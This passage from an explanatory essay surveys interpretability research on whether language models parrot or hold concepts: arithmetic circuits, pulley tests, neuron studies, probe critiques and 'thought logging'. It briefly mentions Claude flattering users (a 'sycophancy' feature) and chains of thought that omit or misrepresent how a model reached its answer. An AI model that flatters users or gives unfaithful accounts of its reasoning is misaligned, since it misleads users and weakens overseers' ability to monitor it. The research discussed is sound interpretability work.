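The sum runs over five values of k. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 1 the wrong answers next to the right one still score 0.998. Larger values of k separate neighbouring numbers better but give high scores to some numbers further away. Only the right answer scores high for every k, so it has the highest sum.

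To see how the rule replaced memorisation, the researchers switched off the parts of the model that computed the rule, and separately switched off everything else. The rule developed gradually while the model still relied on memorised answers, which it later discarded. This happened only because training penalised large weights, which favours a compact rule over a long list of memorised answers.

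Claude learned arithmetic along with everything else, and its method is messy. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one process estimates that the answer is around 92. Others determine that the last digit is 5 and that the last two digits are 95. The model combines these results to get the answer. Beckmann and Queloz mention that researchers have called this a "bag of tricks".

The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, whatever the other digits are. Many people use this fact to check a bill, and a process that uses it works even for sums that nobody has written down. Some of Claude's tricks for addition are therefore rules about numbers and not only regularities about words, although none of them is a full method on its own.

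### Counting pulleys

Other heuristics fail more clearly. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested models on pulley systems. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift an object. With an advantage of two, a person pulls half as hard but twice as far. The models read each diagram as drawing code, and the diagrams included distracting objects and pulleys that added no advantage.

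GPT-4o, the best of four models, gave the correct mechanical advantage for 26.1% of 810 pulley diagrams, compared with about 20% for guessing. The models' estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys and hardly depended on irrelevant details such as ceiling height. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut, because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater mechanical advantage.

In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with one whose parts were in random places. They chose the working one 80.7% of the time, although both had the same number of pulleys. They often gave wrong explanations, such as that the working system had more pulleys. In a third experiment, the useless system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models still available for testing chose correctly 50.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

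*LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), a short conference abstract, covers only the first two experiments and treats them as evidence of internal models of the physical world. The third experiment makes it more likely that the models simply noticed when a diagram was a mess. All the models tested date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones. The researchers looked only at answers, and they acknowledge that settling the question would require examining the models' internals.

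### What a mixture does to the parroting question

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to concepts and general rules. Many of these run at the same time. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

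A study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) suggests that researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. They measured how much small changes to different weights increased a model's average error over many texts. Weights that the model uses for only a few texts affect this average less than weights it uses for many. Removing the weights with little effect made the model much worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

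If this picture is right, the same model could parrot a famous poem and use a concept when it translates "book", so the question of whether it is a parrot has no single answer. It is better to ask which mechanisms produced a particular output. A mixture of mechanisms could also help explain potemkin understanding, since one might produce a correct definition and another a faulty example.

The hardest cases are answers that several mechanisms contribute to. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on logical arguments in which one part of a model correctly followed an argument's form, but other parts responded to its content. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it had an absurd premise, such as "all vegetation is an institution". Researchers could switch off each part separately, as Nanda's team did with addition, and see which errors disappear.

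Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture gives us less reason to trust a model, because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. But people often fail to do this, and someone who adds up a bill carelessly still has the concept of addition. So a model's shortcuts are a good reason to check its work but a weaker reason to deny that it has a concept.

### Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

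Finding the mechanism that produced a model's answer would be easier if each neuron represented one concept. Neurons are units inside each layer that each output one number. For years, most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

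That view was already changing in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could describe a model's computations with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Counting positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing".

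Cammarata thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is relevant to the parroting question because the neuron began by detecting a spelling pattern and came to respond to two expressions with the same meaning.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how useful short descriptions of neurons are. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In one model, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers claim only that most neurons have a few functions that people can describe, not that every neuron has a single meaning.

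That result came from one model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, it may be hard to describe what so many of them do together.

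*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined both what activates a model's neurons and what they add to its output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts usually involved many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

A neuron with a single function need not stand for a concept. In one example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The apostle and the program have little in common except the name, so the neuron's function, though easy to describe, concerns a name. A neuron could also have the single function of making "basketball" more likely after "Michael Jordan". Neurons with a single function make it easier to check whether a model is using a concept,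 but a model could have them whether or not it is using one.

### Whose concepts are the labels?

The main objection to this evidence is that researchers label what they find with their own concepts. If a feature responds most strongly to spiders, a researcher will call it a spider feature, but the model may be tracking small things with many legs, or whatever people tend to write about near the word "web". In the Othello research, for example, the first team looked for black and white discs because people describe the board that way, but the model represented discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

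A feature's label can also be misleading. Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" feature is active when Claude flatters a user, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. Just under half of the features in Anthropic's 2024 study seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did much of the interpreting.

A more basic worry is that these methods find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so a standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible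 explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Something similar happened with Othello. When Li's team plotted the directions their probes had learned, the squares formed a shape like the board. But a weaker, more jumbled version also appeared when they trained probes on random transformations of the moves, so some of the pattern may have come from the method.

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For example, a supposed spider feature might respond to anything people often write about near "web". Researchers could test whether it responds to web designers, and to spiders that don't spin webs. They could also alter the feature and check whether answers about legs, prey and silk change to fit. A random network could not pass the Othello test, because it doesn't play legal moves. The objection is therefore strong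 against labels that rest only on a few striking examples, but much weaker against labels that have predicted the results of interventions.

### From concepts to beliefs

Even a correct list of active concepts doesn't show what a model is thinking. If "spider" and "dangerous" are both active, the model may be representing that the spider is dangerous or that it isn't. Chalmers therefore distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false, and from attitudes to propositions, such as belief and desire. Predicting that a user will fall ill, for example, is very different from wanting it to happen.

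Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain move will win. Davidson tried to work out people's beliefs from their behaviour alone. Chalmers prefers the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 version of the project, which lets an interpreter use every physical fact about a person. Nobody has that much information about a person's brain, but researchers can record nearly everything a language model computes.

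Researchers studying a model's internal states would still need a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers says that most theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information-based theory, a state is about spiders if it normally occurs when spiders are present. On a use-based theory, it is about spiders if it leads to behaviour that makes sense as a response to spiders. Probes mainly test for information, while interventions mainly test for use. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers therefore favours combining them.

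Current methods are far from producing a complete log. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which belonged together. They could then recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only facts of a few kinds they had chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they don't usually show how the concepts combine. Neither method clearly identifies goals. A written chain of thought may state a goal in plain English, but it can leave things out or misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

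A log might also have to include facts about the world outside the model. If Putnam is right that what "water" refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings, activations alone can't determine what a model's word refers to. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the surroundings to the log or using a more neutral description, such as "the clear liquid around here".

To avoid arguments about whether models have minds, Chalmers also allows for a looser kind of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. Such attitudes could still help people predict what a model will do. But if a thermostat can have them, finding them in a model isn't enough to show that the model has the concept of a spider.
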